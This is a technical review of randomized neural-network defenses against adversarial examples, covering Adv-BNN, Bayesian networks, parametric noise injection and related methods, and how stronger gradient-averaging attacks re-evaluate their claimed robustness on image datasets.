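| Dataset | Bound ε | Adversarial training | Adv-BNN |
|---|---|---|---|
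| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 80.3% | 79.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 31.1% | 45.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.07 | 10.3% | 18.6% |
| STL-10 | 0 | 63.2% | 59.9% |
| STL-10 | 0.035 | 27.4% | 37.6% |
| STL-10 | 0.07 | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| ImageNet-143 | 0 | 48.7% | 47.3% |
| ImageNet-143 | 0.01 | 23.0% | 39.3% |
| ImageNet-143 | 0.02 | 7.5% | 24.6% |

Averaging 10 to 20 runs per prediction was enough for stable accuracy. The designers also checked whether their 20-step attack was too short, because another defense had recently looked much weaker once attackers took more steps. They ran up to 1,000 steps, found accuracy barely changed, and concluded that an attacker would gain almost nothing from further effort. They knew the gradients were noisy, but expected the noise to cancel over many steps by the law of large numbers.

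### Zimmermann's re-test

Zimmermann reproduced the original paper's STL-10 results using its code and trained models, then attacked the network by averaging the gradient over several weight draws at each step, as in expectation over transformation (EOT). Each prediction was an average over 40 weight draws. Zimmermann also retuned the training settings of the ordinary adversarially trained network, which made it more robust than the original paper's baseline. Averaging the gradient makes no difference to an attack on that network, because its gradient is the same on every run.

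| Network | Clean | ε = 0.035, one draw | ε = 0.035, averaged | ε = 0.07, one draw | ε = 0.07, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, retuned | 53.9% | 30.6% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN, trained on averaged attacks | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

Averaging lowered Adv-BNN's accuracy by 7.3 points at the smaller bound and 12.5 at the larger one, which put it slightly below the retuned baseline at both.

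The comparison with the baseline is a little unfair to Adv-BNN because Adv-BNN was six points more accurate on clean images. The designers' own baseline was even more accurate on clean images (63.2%) but less robust (27.4% and 7.0%). Adv-BNN falls between the two ordinary networks on all three measures, so it looks like another point on the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

Adv-BNN trained on averaged attacks slightly outperformed the retuned baseline, but Zimmermann doubted that the difference was significant and thought it might come from the choice of training settings. If the test used all 8,000 STL-10 test images, the 0.6-point lead at ε = 0.035 is within sampling error, while the 2.6-point lead at ε = 0.07 exceeds it. However, retuning alone had improved ordinary adversarial training by 3.8 points at ε = 0.07.

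Zimmermann's re-test is a short, single-author comment covering one dataset. It leaves out CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-143 because of problems in the published code, so the largest reported gains remain untested. I expect those gains would shrink too, because the mechanism doesn't depend on the dataset. Feng and colleagues accept the re-test and add that any remaining robustness might come entirely from the adversarial training.

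### Why more steps did not help

Zimmermann's attacks ran for 150 steps, and further steps did not make them more successful. The designers had seen the same plateau in their own attack and taken it as evidence that the attack was adequate. But even when more steps no longer helped, averaging the gradients lowered accuracy by up to 12.5 points.

A constant step size can produce such a plateau. In the earlier example with steps of 2/255, single-draw gradients left a pixel just under halfway to the bound on average, however long the attack ran. When the attack averaged ten draws at each step, the pixel settled about 86% of the way to the bound.

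The designers' argument from the law of large numbers would hold if the attack's steps shrank over time, because later steps would then average out. With constant steps, the image keeps moving back and forth, and a plateau shows only that the noise and the step size have reached a balance. An evaluator who sees a plateau still has to try more draws per step or smaller steps.

### The theory of vanishing gradients

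Averaging is a strong attack when the average gradient points somewhere useful. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, argued that for an ideal Bayesian network it does not. Their theorem states that

E[ ∇L(f(x; w), y) ] = 0

for almost every image x that the data could contain, when w comes from the posterior. If so, no number of draws would give an attacker a direction to follow. The theorem assumes that:

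- the network has infinitely many hidden units
- it has trained to convergence on unlimited data, so it makes no errors on any real image
- real images form a smooth surface within the space of all possible pixel values
- the weights come from the exact posterior, not an approximation
- the prior is uninformative, meaning that it does not favor one well-fitting network over another.

In the proof, the loss is zero everywhere on the surface of real images, so any slope must point off the surface. Training data don't determine how a network behaves there. For every network whose loss rises in some direction off the surface, there is another that agrees with it on all real images but has the opposite slope. Both fit the data equally well, so the posterior gives them equal weight and their slopes cancel.

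The last step has a gap, because an opposite network can exist without the posterior containing as many networks of one kind as of the other. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), by an overlapping team of Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, describes the cancellation as a conjecture in the earlier paper and proves it for the special case where the real images form a flat subspace, such as a plane through the origin.

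Their proof uses the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network behaves like a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its average prediction has the form

m(x) = Σ cᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

where the xᵢ are the training images, the cᵢ are fixed numbers and K measures similarity. For these networks, K depends on x only through the products x·x and x·xᵢ. Moving x in a direction v changes those products at the rates 2v·x and v·xᵢ. If v is perpendicular to the subspace that contains all the images, both rates are zero, so the average prediction has no slope in that direction.

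Real photographs do not form a flat subspace, but Bortolussi and colleagues expect the result to hold approximately when the surface containing the photographs is nearly flat around each image, because distant training images often have little influence. They also drop the requirement of unlimited data, but then the loss can still slope along the surface, and an attacker can follow that slope.

### Why a zero gradient is not enough

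A gradient describes the loss only at one point, but an attacker may move anywhere within the perturbation bound. Suppose the correct class's score exceeds its rival's by 1 − 2,500t² after a change of size t in some direction. The slope is zero at t = 0, but any change larger than 0.02 makes the network misclassify the image. An attacker who starts from a random point near the image, such as t = 0.001, finds a slope of −5 and can follow it.

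The same thing can happen in the flat-subspace proof. A perpendicular move of length t leaves x·x unchanged to first order but adds t² to it, so the prediction can change, and the theorem doesn't limit by how much.

The loss gradient in the 2020 theorem also vanishes for a simpler reason. A smooth loss that is never negative is at its minimum wherever it equals zero, so its gradient there is zero. This applies to a single ordinary network as much as to an average over many, and ordinary networks with almost no loss on their training images still have adversarial examples close to those images. The 2022 proof avoids this problem because it concerns the gradient of the network's output rather than its loss.

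PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient with a consistent sign works as well as a large one. Carbone and colleagues acknowledge this and say they have no rigorous way to tell how close a real network is to their limit.

The gradients also cancel only in the average. Bortolussi and colleagues point out that the gradients of the individual networks generally do not vanish, so each network may be vulnerable on its own. An attacker can draw a few sets of weights, hold them fixed and search for a change to the input that fools all the resulting networks, as Carlini and Wagner did with dropout masks. The theorem of Bortolussi and colleagues covers only gradient-based attacks. Protection from those attacks is weaker than robustness and could amount to gradient masking.

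### The first experiments and their errors

Carbone and colleagues tested Bayesian networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST at ε = 0.1, with gradients averaged over 250 weight draws. They compared PGD with a random attack, which adds or subtracts 0.1 at each pixel by coin toss. These are the resulting accuracies:

| Dataset and training method | Random attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 97.0% |
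| MNIST, variational | 95.6% | 93.8% |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 82.6% |
| FashionMNIST, variational | 74.4% | 91.6% |

Random noise did more damage than PGD in three of four cases. The paper presented this as confirmation that the gradients had vanished. Athalye and colleagues also listed it as a warning sign of gradient masking.

Feng and colleagues examined the published code and found that the gradients had vanished partly because the networks produced very large class scores. If the correct class's score is 200 higher than the others, the probability of any other class is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, making the gradient zero too. Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while computing the attack, then tested the resulting images on the original networks.

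The code also applied the softmax function twice. Softmax turns class scores into probabilities, and Bayesian networks apply it before averaging, but the attack code applied it again to the probabilities. With ten classes, if the network assigns all the probability to the right class, the second softmax lowers that class's probability from 1 to 0.23. If the network assigns it all to a wrong class, the second softmax raises the right class's probability from 0 to 0.09. This distorts the loss that the attack is meant to raise. A third fault was that the attack averaged gradients instead of attacking the averaged prediction.

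With these faults corrected, 40 steps of PGD reduced accuracy on MNIST to 2.2% for the HMC network and 0.07% for the variational one. The original figures were 97.0% and 93.8%, but the contrast is somewhat exaggerated because Feng and colleagues say their attack used ε = 0.3, while the original paper gives 0.1. They don't separate the effect of the larger bound from that of the corrections.

They found similar problems elsewhere. One 2021 method for regularizing Bayesian networks had been tested with gradients from a single random network and PGD steps thousands of times larger than the perturbation bound. Correcting the evaluation lowered the method's measured accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.16 from 11.4% to 4.2%. They dispute that the experiments support the theory of vanishing gradients, but not the theory itself.

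### Bayesian and ordinary networks compared

Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks and attacked the averaged prediction with 40 steps of PGD, using ten weight draws per step. Accuracy under attack was about the same with and without random weights:

| Network | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | FashionMNIST, ε = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.1% | 8.0% | 4.7% |
| Bayesian, variational | 0.6% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
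| Bayesian, HMC | 0.6% | 6.7% | – |

The first two columns are for a small convolutional network and the third is for ResNet-18. The HMC results matter most for the theory, because HMC comes closest to the exact posterior. However, the network used for HMC had only about 100,000 weights, and nobody has run the test on a large network, which would need a supercomputer.

These bounds are large enough to break any undefended network, so a modest advantage might not show. Bortolussi and colleagues report an advantage on MNIST at ε = 0.1, where accuracy under PGD was 33.4% for an ordinary network, 50.8% for a variational one and 86.4% for HMC. HMC had lower clean accuracy, at 91.4% against 98.4% for the ordinary network. Their attack took 15 steps and averaged the gradients of 50 draws, so a stronger attack might narrow the gap. When Feng and colleagues tried smaller bounds, accuracy varied a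 great deal with the random seed and training settings, and they found no marked advantage for Bayesian networks.

Some apparent evidence for Bayesian robustness comes from transfer attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks* (Pang, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) reports 73% to 79% accuracy for Bayesian networks on German traffic signs under PGD at ε = 0.10, compared with 2.4% for an ordinary network. Pang, Cheng and colleagues computed all the adversarial examples on the ordinary network. Their result shows that these examples often fail to transfer, but an attacker with access to the Bayesian network could compute examples on it directly.

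### Newer Bayesian defenses

The most recent work no longer treats random weights alone as a defense. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) attacked an undefended variational network on MNIST with 50 steps of PGD, limiting total distortion to 2, and its accuracy fell from 96% to 6%.

They then trained Bayesian networks on a random distribution of attacks, to represent uncertainty about what the attacker will do. In the simplest version, half of each training batch consisted of one-step adversarial examples with Gaussian noise added. That network kept 67% accuracy under the same attack, compared with 14% for one trained on one-step examples without the noise. Training on a mixture of several attack types gave 70%. The 14% baseline used a weak form of adversarial training, so these results do not show that the method beats training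 on multi-step PGD.

The same team's *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) presents attacks on the network's uncertainty estimates as well as its predictions. The attacks need only samples of the network's predictions, and small changes to the input made the uncertainty estimates of variational networks unreliable. This undermines the hope that a Bayesian network would at least show high uncertainty when attacked.

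Adversarial training may also be incompatible with Bayesian inference. Feng and colleagues argue that because Adv-BNN replaces the training data with adversarial examples, maximizing its objective no longer approximates the original model's posterior. Bayesian Adversarial Learning, a 2018 method, alternates between sampling altered data and sampling weights, and Arce and colleagues prove that no joint distribution is consistent with both sampling rules. These objections mean that the random weights can't be interpreted as uncertainty about the right model, but not that the networks are less robust.

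*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) builds the attack into the definition of the posterior and bounds the expected loss on new data under attack. Its results are mainly for linear regression, where the worst attack has an exact formula, and do not yet extend to deep networks.

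## Parametric noise injection

Rakin and colleagues proposed parametric noise injection in 2018 and combined it with adversarial training. The method adds Gaussian noise to a network's weights and learns one noise strength per layer, whereas Adv-BNN learns one for every weight. On CIFAR-10, the combination beat adversarial training alone by almost seven percentage points under their attack, but with the noise switched off, the same network did worse than the one trained without noise.

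Later tests that averaged gradients over noise draws barely lowered the defense's score. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2022) cut it to 13.7% with a stronger attack, but did not run that attack on a plain adversarially trained network for comparison.

### One learned number per layer

Let v be all the weights of one layer. On every run, the network replaces each weight vᵢ with

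ṽᵢ = vᵢ + α · ηᵢ

where ηᵢ is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and α is the learned number for that layer. The method sets σ to the standard deviation of the layer's own weights:

σ = √( (1/N) · Σ (vᵢ − μ)² )

with N the number of weights and μ their mean. The 2018 paper prints this formula without the square. Taken literally, that would make σ zero in every layer, because deviations from a mean always add up to zero. The 2019 conference version omits the formula.

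If a layer's weights have a standard deviation of 0.05 and its α is 0.146, the value that the first layer of the designers' ResNet-20 learned, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.146 × 0.05 = 0.0073. A weight of 0.10 typically varies by about 7% between runs, while a weight of 0.005 changes sign in about a quarter of them.

The noise scales with σ, so doubling every weight doubles the noise too. Training therefore cannot make the noise smaller relative to the weights by enlarging them, and has to reduce α instead.

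The method adds only 20 parameters to a ResNet-20 that has about 270,000, and it needs only one run of the network to classify each image. The same formula can also add noise to a layer's input or output, with v standing for those values instead of the weights.

### Why the noise tends to disappear

Backpropagation adjusts α along with the weights. For one noise draw, the gradient is

∂L/∂α = Σ (∂L/∂ṽᵢ) · ηᵢ

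which can have either sign. For Gaussian noise, its average over draws has a simple form:

E[∂L/∂α] = α · σ² · E[tr(H)]

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Training settles where the loss curves upward around the weights, so the trace is usually positive and gradient descent keeps reducing α toward zero. The designers started every α at 0.25 and exempted it from weight decay, which would have pushed it the same way. After ordinary training, every layer's α was still below 0.01. The network scored 92.11% on clean images and 0.00% under projected gradient descent (PGD), the same as a network with no defense.

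Adversarial training can keep α above zero. The designers minimized a loss that gives equal weight to clean images and to adversarial examples generated during training. They describe the result as a balance in which too much noise hurts accuracy on both kinds of image and too little has no regularizing effect. The formula for the average gradient suggests how this works. An adversarial example is chosen to give a high loss for particular weights, so random changes to those weights may well lower the loss. Where that happens, the trace is negative and gradient descent increases α.

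This also suggests why the noise has to be present when the training attacks are generated. The designers tried leaving it out of the attack while keeping it in the rest of training. In one layer α rose to 5.856, making the noise almost six times as large as the spread of the weights, and in all the others it fell to 0.006 or less. Accuracy was 71.00% on clean images and 18.11% under PGD. The designers blame exploding gradients, but α may have grown so large because this lowered the training loss. The training examples targeted the noise-free network, so large noise could easily defeat them by making the network behave differently. This helps much less when the attack includes the noise.

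With noise in both places, ResNet-20 kept substantial noise in its first five layers, where α was 0.146, 0.081, 0.049, 0.097 and 0.771. In three middle layers α ended between 0.02 and 0.04, and in the other twelve it ended at 0.008 or below. Most of the randomness is therefore in the fifth layer. A skip connection carries the signal around that layer, which may be why the network can tolerate so much noise there.

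Others found that training tends to shrink the learned noise. *Learn2Perturb* (Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues, 2020), which proposes a successor to parametric noise injection, reports that the average α in a ResNet-18 fell close to zero as training went on, so the number of training epochs matters. One layer can still be noisy when the average is low, as in the original designers' ResNet-20, where the average is only 0.06. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) tried to learn the noise strengths of random self-ensemble in a similar way, but training usually reduced the noise too far and left the network much less robust.

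### Results with the noise on and off

The method's designers tested it mainly against seven steps of PGD at ε = 8/255, with the network's noise resampled at each step. Under this attack, ResNet-20 had 45.94% accuracy with weight noise, compared with 39.14% after plain adversarial training. With the noise switched off for both the attack and the test, the noise-trained network had 31.45% accuracy.

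The first two figures show a gain of 6.8 points over plain adversarial training. With the noise turned off at test time, the weights trained with noise scored 7.7 points lower than plain adversarial training, so training with noise did not make the weights themselves more robust. Turning the noise on adds 14.5 points to the same weights' score, so the whole gain depends on noise at test time. Those 14.5 points could reflect real robustness or an attack that handles noise badly.

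The underlying network was also slightly more accurate on clean images than the plain one, at 85.48% against 83.84%. Training on weaker adversarial examples would be expected to raise clean accuracy and reduce robustness. The noise may have weakened the attacks during training, just as it may weaken them in the test.

The designers repeated the comparison on deeper and wider networks. Accuracy under the same attack was:

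| Network | Plain adversarial training | Weight noise on | Weight noise off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 39.1% | 45.9% | 31.6% |
| ResNet-32 | 42.1% | 43.5% | 35.3% |
| ResNet-44 | 40.8% | 48.5% | 39.6% |
| ResNet-56 | 40.1% | 46.3% | 41.6% |
| ResNet-20, 1.5 times as wide | 42.0% | 46.7% | 38.4% |
| ResNet-20, twice as wide | 43.1% | 46.1% | 39.1% |
| ResNet-20, four times as wide | 46.1% | 49.1% | 43.8% |

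ResNet-56 is the only network that did better than its plain counterpart when the noise was turned off at test time. Taken at face value, training with noise accounts for 1.5 points of its 6.2-point gain, and noise at test time for the other 4.7. But the 1.5 points could be chance. Differences of one or two points between training runs seem likely, because the plain networks got slightly worse from ResNet-32 to ResNet-56, although larger networks generally do better under adversarial training. The published error margins are too small to cover such differences and probably reflect repeated attacks on one trained network.

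In the other six networks, the noise-off score is 1.2 to 7.5 points lower than the plain score. The difference is largest in the two smallest networks.

### Noise on weights, activations and inputs

Rakin and colleagues also compared different places for the noise in ResNet-20, learning α in the same way each time:

| Where the noise enters | Clean, noise on | PGD, noise on | PGD, noise off |
|---|---|---|---|
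| Weights | 84.89% | 45.94% | 31.45% |
| Image only | 85.10% | 43.25% | 34.87% |
| Output of each layer | 85.22% | 43.83% | 33.93% |
| Input of each layer | 84.66% | 43.63% | 33.53% |
| Weights and layer outputs | 85.12% | 43.57% | 33.23% |
| Weights and layer inputs | 84.33% | 43.80% | 33.30% |

Weight noise did best by about two points, though the designers admit that they don't fully understand why. They suspect it is because weight noise disturbs each connection separately, whereas activation noise disturbs a whole unit at once. That does not explain why adding activation noise to weight noise made the result worse. Noise on the image alone did nearly as well as noise on the input of every layer.

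Weight noise scores highest with the noise on and lowest with it off, and the reverse is true for image noise. If the noise mainly made weights more robust during training, the types of noise that score higher with the noise on should also score higher with it off. The opposite pattern fits noise that hinders attacks, since the more it hinders them, the better the network looks in the test and the less it learns from its training examples.

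### The designers' case against gradient masking

The designers concluded that their gain did not come from weakening the attack. One argument, in Rakin and colleagues' 2019 version, is that a defense that regularizes a network should raise accuracy under attack without lowering clean accuracy, as theirs did. But noise that only disrupts the attack could do the same if it is mild enough not to lower clean accuracy. The noise-off test measures regularization more directly, and it shows none in six of seven networks.

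They also went through the five warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues and reported that their defense showed none of them.

Iterative attacks are stronger than one-step attacks against parametric noise injection. ResNet-20's accuracy was 54.48% under the fast gradient sign method and 45.94% under PGD. The order was reversed for activation pruning. However, this result doesn't show that seven steps of PGD are enough to measure the network's robustness.

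Accuracy fell steadily to zero as the designers raised the perturbation bound, so the gradients do carry useful information. Jeddi and colleagues also tested the noisy network with a Carlini–Wagner attack, which has no bound. When the attack only had to change the label, the noisy network kept 66.9% accuracy, while a plain adversarially trained network kept none. When the wrong class had to win by a margin of 1, the noisy network kept 34.0%, and at a margin of 5 it kept 0.8%. The 66.9% figure is therefore weak evidence of robustness, because changes that barely fool the network under one noise draw often fail under the next, as they did with defensive dropout.

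The designers never tested whether random sampling finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, which would be a sign of obfuscated gradients. They reasoned that this sign matters only if gradient-based attacks fail, and theirs succeeded at larger perturbation bounds. But the sign concerns images on which PGD fails at the bound being tested, and at 8/255 PGD failed on nearly half of the test images.

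The last sign of gradient obfuscation is a black-box attack that succeeds more often than a white-box one. The test for it used two ResNet-18 networks, one trained with noise and one without. The noisy network had 75.13% accuracy on adversarial examples made from the plain network, and the plain network had 75.23% on examples made from the noisy one. Both attacks were far weaker than a direct white-box attack, so the defense does not show this sign.

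The designers go further and infer from the near-equal scores that noise has a negligible effect on the strength of PGD. The two scores belong to different target networks, so their closeness could be a coincidence. Testing both sets of examples on the same third network is a fairer comparison, and the transfer tests of Jeddi and colleagues allow this. With ResNet-20, Jeddi and colleagues' own defended model had an accuracy of 56.75% on examples from the plain network and 59.31% on examples from the noisy network. With ResNet-18, the figures were 65.58% and 64.61%. Neither set of examples was consistently stronger, which supports the designers' inference, at least for the part of an attack that transfers to other networks.

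However, a separately trained network is a poor substitute for the target. The attack that exposed activation pruning's weakness used the defended network's own weights with the randomness switched off. Parametric noise injection's designers had already generated adversarial examples this way in their noise-off test, but they don't report how the noisy network performs on them, and nobody else seems to have published that result.

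The ZOO attack estimates gradients by comparing the network's outputs for slightly different images. It succeeded on 57.72% of 200 images against weight noise and on nearly 80% against adversarial training alone. Because the noise changes between queries, it makes these estimates less accurate, so the lower success rate is weak evidence that the network is more robust.

Their final argument is that more attack steps did not break the defense. On ResNet-18, accuracy stopped falling at about 40 steps, and at 100 it was still higher than with plain adversarial training. They argue that if the gain came from noisy gradients, more steps should eventually have removed it. As with Adv-BNN, however, a plateau does not show that the attack was adequate. Eustratiadis and colleagues also did not find a plateau in the ResNet-18 they retrained, where accuracy fell from 49.4% at 10 steps of PGD to 31.4%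 at 100.

### Independent tests

A sound test of the method would average gradients over a stated number of draws, take many steps, and run the same attack on a plain adversarially trained network. For randomized defenses, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), the paper that introduced AutoAttack, averages 20 gradients per step and scores each attack over five runs. No published test of parametric noise injection appears to meet all three conditions and give the resulting figures. The main results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 are:

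| Test | Network | Steps | Gradients per step | Weight noise | Plain adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakin and colleagues | ResNet-20 | 7 | 1 | 45.9% | 39.1% |
| Jeddi and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 7 | 1 | 49.4% | 43.9% |
| Nemcovsky and colleagues | Wide ResNet-34 | 10 | 1 | 52.9% | 46.6% |
| Jeddi and colleagues, averaged | Not stated | Not stated | 80 | 48.7% | – |
| Eustratiadis and colleagues, averaged | ResNet-18 | 10 | 16 | 49.1% | – |
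| Eustratiadis and colleagues, averaged and smoothed | ResNet-18 | 10 | 256 | 34.8% | – |
| Eustratiadis and colleagues, averaged and smoothed | ResNet-18 | 100 | 256 | 13.7% | – |

The first three rows show that the designers' result is reproducible. When the attack uses single-draw gradients and few steps, weight noise raises accuracy under attack by five to seven points on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, *Smoothed Inference for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Nemcovsky, Zheltonozhskii and colleagues, 2019) reports a gain of only 1.2 points, from 26.15% to 27.33%, and a drop of about four points in clean accuracy.

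Expectation over transformation (EOT) makes little difference by itself. If Jeddi and colleagues ran their 80-draw attack on the same ResNet-18, averaging lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and left it 4.8 points above the plain network's. Eustratiadis and colleagues found a drop of 1.5 points with 16 draws. Small drops make sense for this defense because the backward pass uses the same noisy weights as the forward pass. The gradient's relative error at each layer is therefore roughly α, which is tiny in most layers, so averaging has little noise to remove.

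Eustratiadis and colleagues argue that averaging at one point misses another problem, which is that the loss is rough from one point to the next. Their attack adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the image itself, and averages over m noisy copies as well as n draws of the weights:

ĝ = (1/mn) · Σᵢ Σⱼ ∇L(f(x′ + uᵢ; zⱼ), y)

Here uᵢ is the noise on copy i of the image, and m and n are both 16. Accuracy was 50.6% after ten steps of plain PGD, 49.1% when the attack averaged over weights alone, 48.7% when it averaged over image copies alone, and 34.8% when it averaged over both.

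The combined attack uses 256 gradients per step, and each of the others uses 16. Eustratiadis and colleagues also tried up to 32 samples of one kind, which did not match the combination, but they did not try 256 draws of the weights alone. That comparison matters because the defended network is an ordinary network for any fixed draw, so some of the roughness may come from using new weights at each point. Averaging over enough draws would remove that part. Jeddi and colleagues found that 80 draws had only a small effect, which is evidence against this explanation.

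If the final figure of 13.7% is representative, the method is far less robust than plain adversarial training. In the designers' own test, the plain ResNet-18, which had no noise to mislead the attack, also stopped losing accuracy after about 40 steps. But there are two reasons to be cautious about the 13.7% figure. With the noise off, the designers' widest ResNet-20 kept 43.8% under seven steps of PGD, and it would be surprising if turning the noise on made a similar network so much weaker. The retrained networks also behave oddly elsewhere. On CIFAR-100, Eustratiadis and colleagues measured 51.6% for a noisy Wide ResNet-34 under ten steps of PGD, almost twice the 27.33% that Nemcovsky and colleagues found for the same architecture, bound and number of steps. The two teams' networks or attacks must have differed in some important way.

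Attacks that use only the network's outputs do not settle the question. Nemcovsky and colleagues tried one of these, NAttack, on ResNet-20. It reduced the accuracy of a network with plain adversarial training to 33.11%, below the 39.14% under seven-step PGD, so seven-step PGD overstates the plain network's robustness too. A network with weight noise and extra noise on the image kept 47.17% accuracy under NAttack. The gap between the two networks is larger than under PGD, which may mean that the noise obstructs NAttack more than it obstructs PGD.

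Only Dziedzic and Krishnan used averaged gradients to compare the noisy and plain networks. They trained both versions of ResNet-20 as the defense's designers had, and attacked them with PGD for up to 1,000 steps and with the Carlini–Wagner attack. They present the results as curves and do not state how many noise draws they averaged for this defense. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the two networks were about equally robust at most levels of distortion, and the noisy one was slightly more robust only when the distortion was large.

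The original paper's Carlini–Wagner test also shows a smaller advantage for noise than its PGD test. In the widest ResNet-20, the attack needed an average distortion of 1.95 to fool the noisy network and 1.97 to fool the plain one. In ResNet-18, it needed about 10% more distortion to fool the noisy network (2.62) than the plain one (2.39).

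## Later networks with trained or sampled randomness

Parametric noise injection loses much of its noise during training, and several later methods were designed to prevent this. Learn2Perturb, simple and effective stochastic networks, and weight-covariance alignment reward the network for keeping its noise, while constrained random weights set a minimum for it. Random normalization and random projection filters randomly choose or draw some of the network's components on every run instead of adding noise.

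All of these designs did well in their designers' tests. However, a stronger attack from 2022 cut the accuracy of the three that reward noise to between 12.5% and 37.6% on CIFAR-10, less than adversarial training alone usually achieves. The designs that sample components still look strong, but their main results come from attacks that handle randomness poorly.

### Learn2Perturb

Jeddi and colleagues gave each entry h of a layer's output its own noise strength θ, so that the next layer receives h + θz, with z Gaussian. A ResNet-20 with noise after each of its nine blocks has about 86,000 noise strengths, compared with 20 in parametric noise injection. Training minimizes

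L(W, θ) − (γ/τ) · Σ √θ

where L gives equal weight to clean images and seven-step PGD examples, W stands for the network's weights, and γ is 0.0001. The second term rewards noise. It pushes each θ upward in proportion to 1/√θ, so the push is a hundred times as strong at θ = 0.0001 as at θ = 1. The divisor τ follows the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, with one term per epoch, so by the end of training the push is about a sixth of its initial strength and the noise can settle.

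Jeddi and colleagues trained the network for 20 epochs without noise and then alternated between two updates:

1. Hold the noise strengths fixed and update the weights to lower the classification loss.
2. Hold the weights fixed and update the noise strengths to lower the full loss, resetting any that fall below a set minimum.

The average noise strength θ rose and then leveled off, whereas in parametric noise injection it fell close to zero. But θ is an absolute size, and the network can offset it with larger activations, so a rising θ doesn't prove that the noise grew relative to the signal.

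Under seven steps of PGD at ε = 8/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was:

| Network | Plain adversarial training | Parametric noise injection | Learn2Perturb, reward only | Learn2Perturb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 39.1% | 45.9% | 50.2% | 51.1% |
| ResNet-56 | 40.1% | 46.3% | 53.3% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 43.9% | 49.4% | 53.3% | 56.1% |

In the "reward only" version, the classification loss does not affect the noise strengths. This version came within three points of the full method, so most of the gain came from having more noise rather than from learning where to put it. Its clean accuracy was two to three points lower.

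Jeddi and colleagues also ran PGD with expectation over transformation (EOT), averaging over 80 noise draws at each step. Learn2Perturb kept 53.3% accuracy. If the network tested was the ResNet-18, averaging lowered its accuracy by only 2.7 points.

Another comparison in the Learn2Perturb paper lists the same PGD accuracy, 54.62% ± 0.06, for both Learn2Perturb and Adv-BNN at each of three network depths. For one of those Adv-BNN networks, the paper reports only 50.29% under a weaker, one-step attack. Most of the six identical entries must be copying errors, so they can't support the paper's claim that Learn2Perturb is consistently robust across network sizes.

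### Noise just before the last layer

Learn2Perturb depends on adversarial training, but the simple and effective stochastic network of Yu and colleagues (2021) trains on clean images. It adds noise only to the features that enter the last layer. Each feature has a learned noise strength σⱼ, and the training loss falls as the entropy of the noise rises. For independent Gaussian noise, the entropy is Σ ln σⱼ plus a constant, so reducing any σⱼ toward zero greatly increases the loss. *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2020) reports that the network had 92.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 74.3% under the one-step fast gradient sign method, but lists no PGD result for it.

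Their own design adds noise in the same place but also learns its shape. For two classes, the network's score is

s(x) = w · (f(x) + z) + b

where f(x) stands for the features, w for the last layer's weights, and z for Gaussian noise with covariance matrix C. The noise changes the score by w·z, which has variance wᵀCw. Noise perpendicular to w has no effect on the decision.

Suppose w = (3, 4). Independent noise with variance 1 in each feature gives the score a variance of 25. Noise with the same total variance, concentrated along w, gives the score a variance of 50. With 32 features, the number the designers used for ten-class datasets, concentrating the noise along w would multiply the score's variance by 32.

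Independent noise can line up with w only if w lies along a single feature, which restricts the classifier. Correlated noise can point in any direction, so the designers generate z by multiplying independent Gaussian noise by a learned triangular matrix M, which makes C = MMᵀ.

Their theorem explains why alignment might help. Let Δ be the most that an allowed change to the image can move the noise-free score, and let v = √(wᵀCw) be the standard deviation of the noisy score. Then an attack can raise the probability of an error by at most

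Δ / (v√(2π)) ≈ 0.4 · Δ/v

This holds because the cumulative normal distribution never rises faster than 1/√(2π), the same fact that limits how fast an averaged prediction can change under Gaussian noise. The training loss for several classes is

L − Σ ln(wᵢᵀCwᵢ) + a penalty on large w and C

with one term in the sum for each class.

The theorem limits the gap between clean and attacked accuracy only when Δ is small compared with v. If an attacker can move the score by 2.5 standard deviations, the bound reaches 1 and is useless. Nothing in the loss keeps Δ small, and the penalty doesn't cover the layers that compute f(x), so these layers can enlarge the features, which raises Δ and leaves v unchanged. The designers found that the bound held for a linear classifier that separates zeros from ones in MNIST, where Δ has an exact formula. They don't compute the bound for a deep network.

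With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the aligned network had 93.2% clean accuracy, compared with 93.3% for the undefended network. Ten steps of PGD, averaged over 50 noise draws per step, reduced the aligned network's accuracy to 71.4%. The same attack reduced the undefended network to 3.9% and a version with independent noise to 55.9%. Without averaging, the attack reduced the aligned network's accuracy only to 75.1%.

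### Reasons to doubt the alignment results

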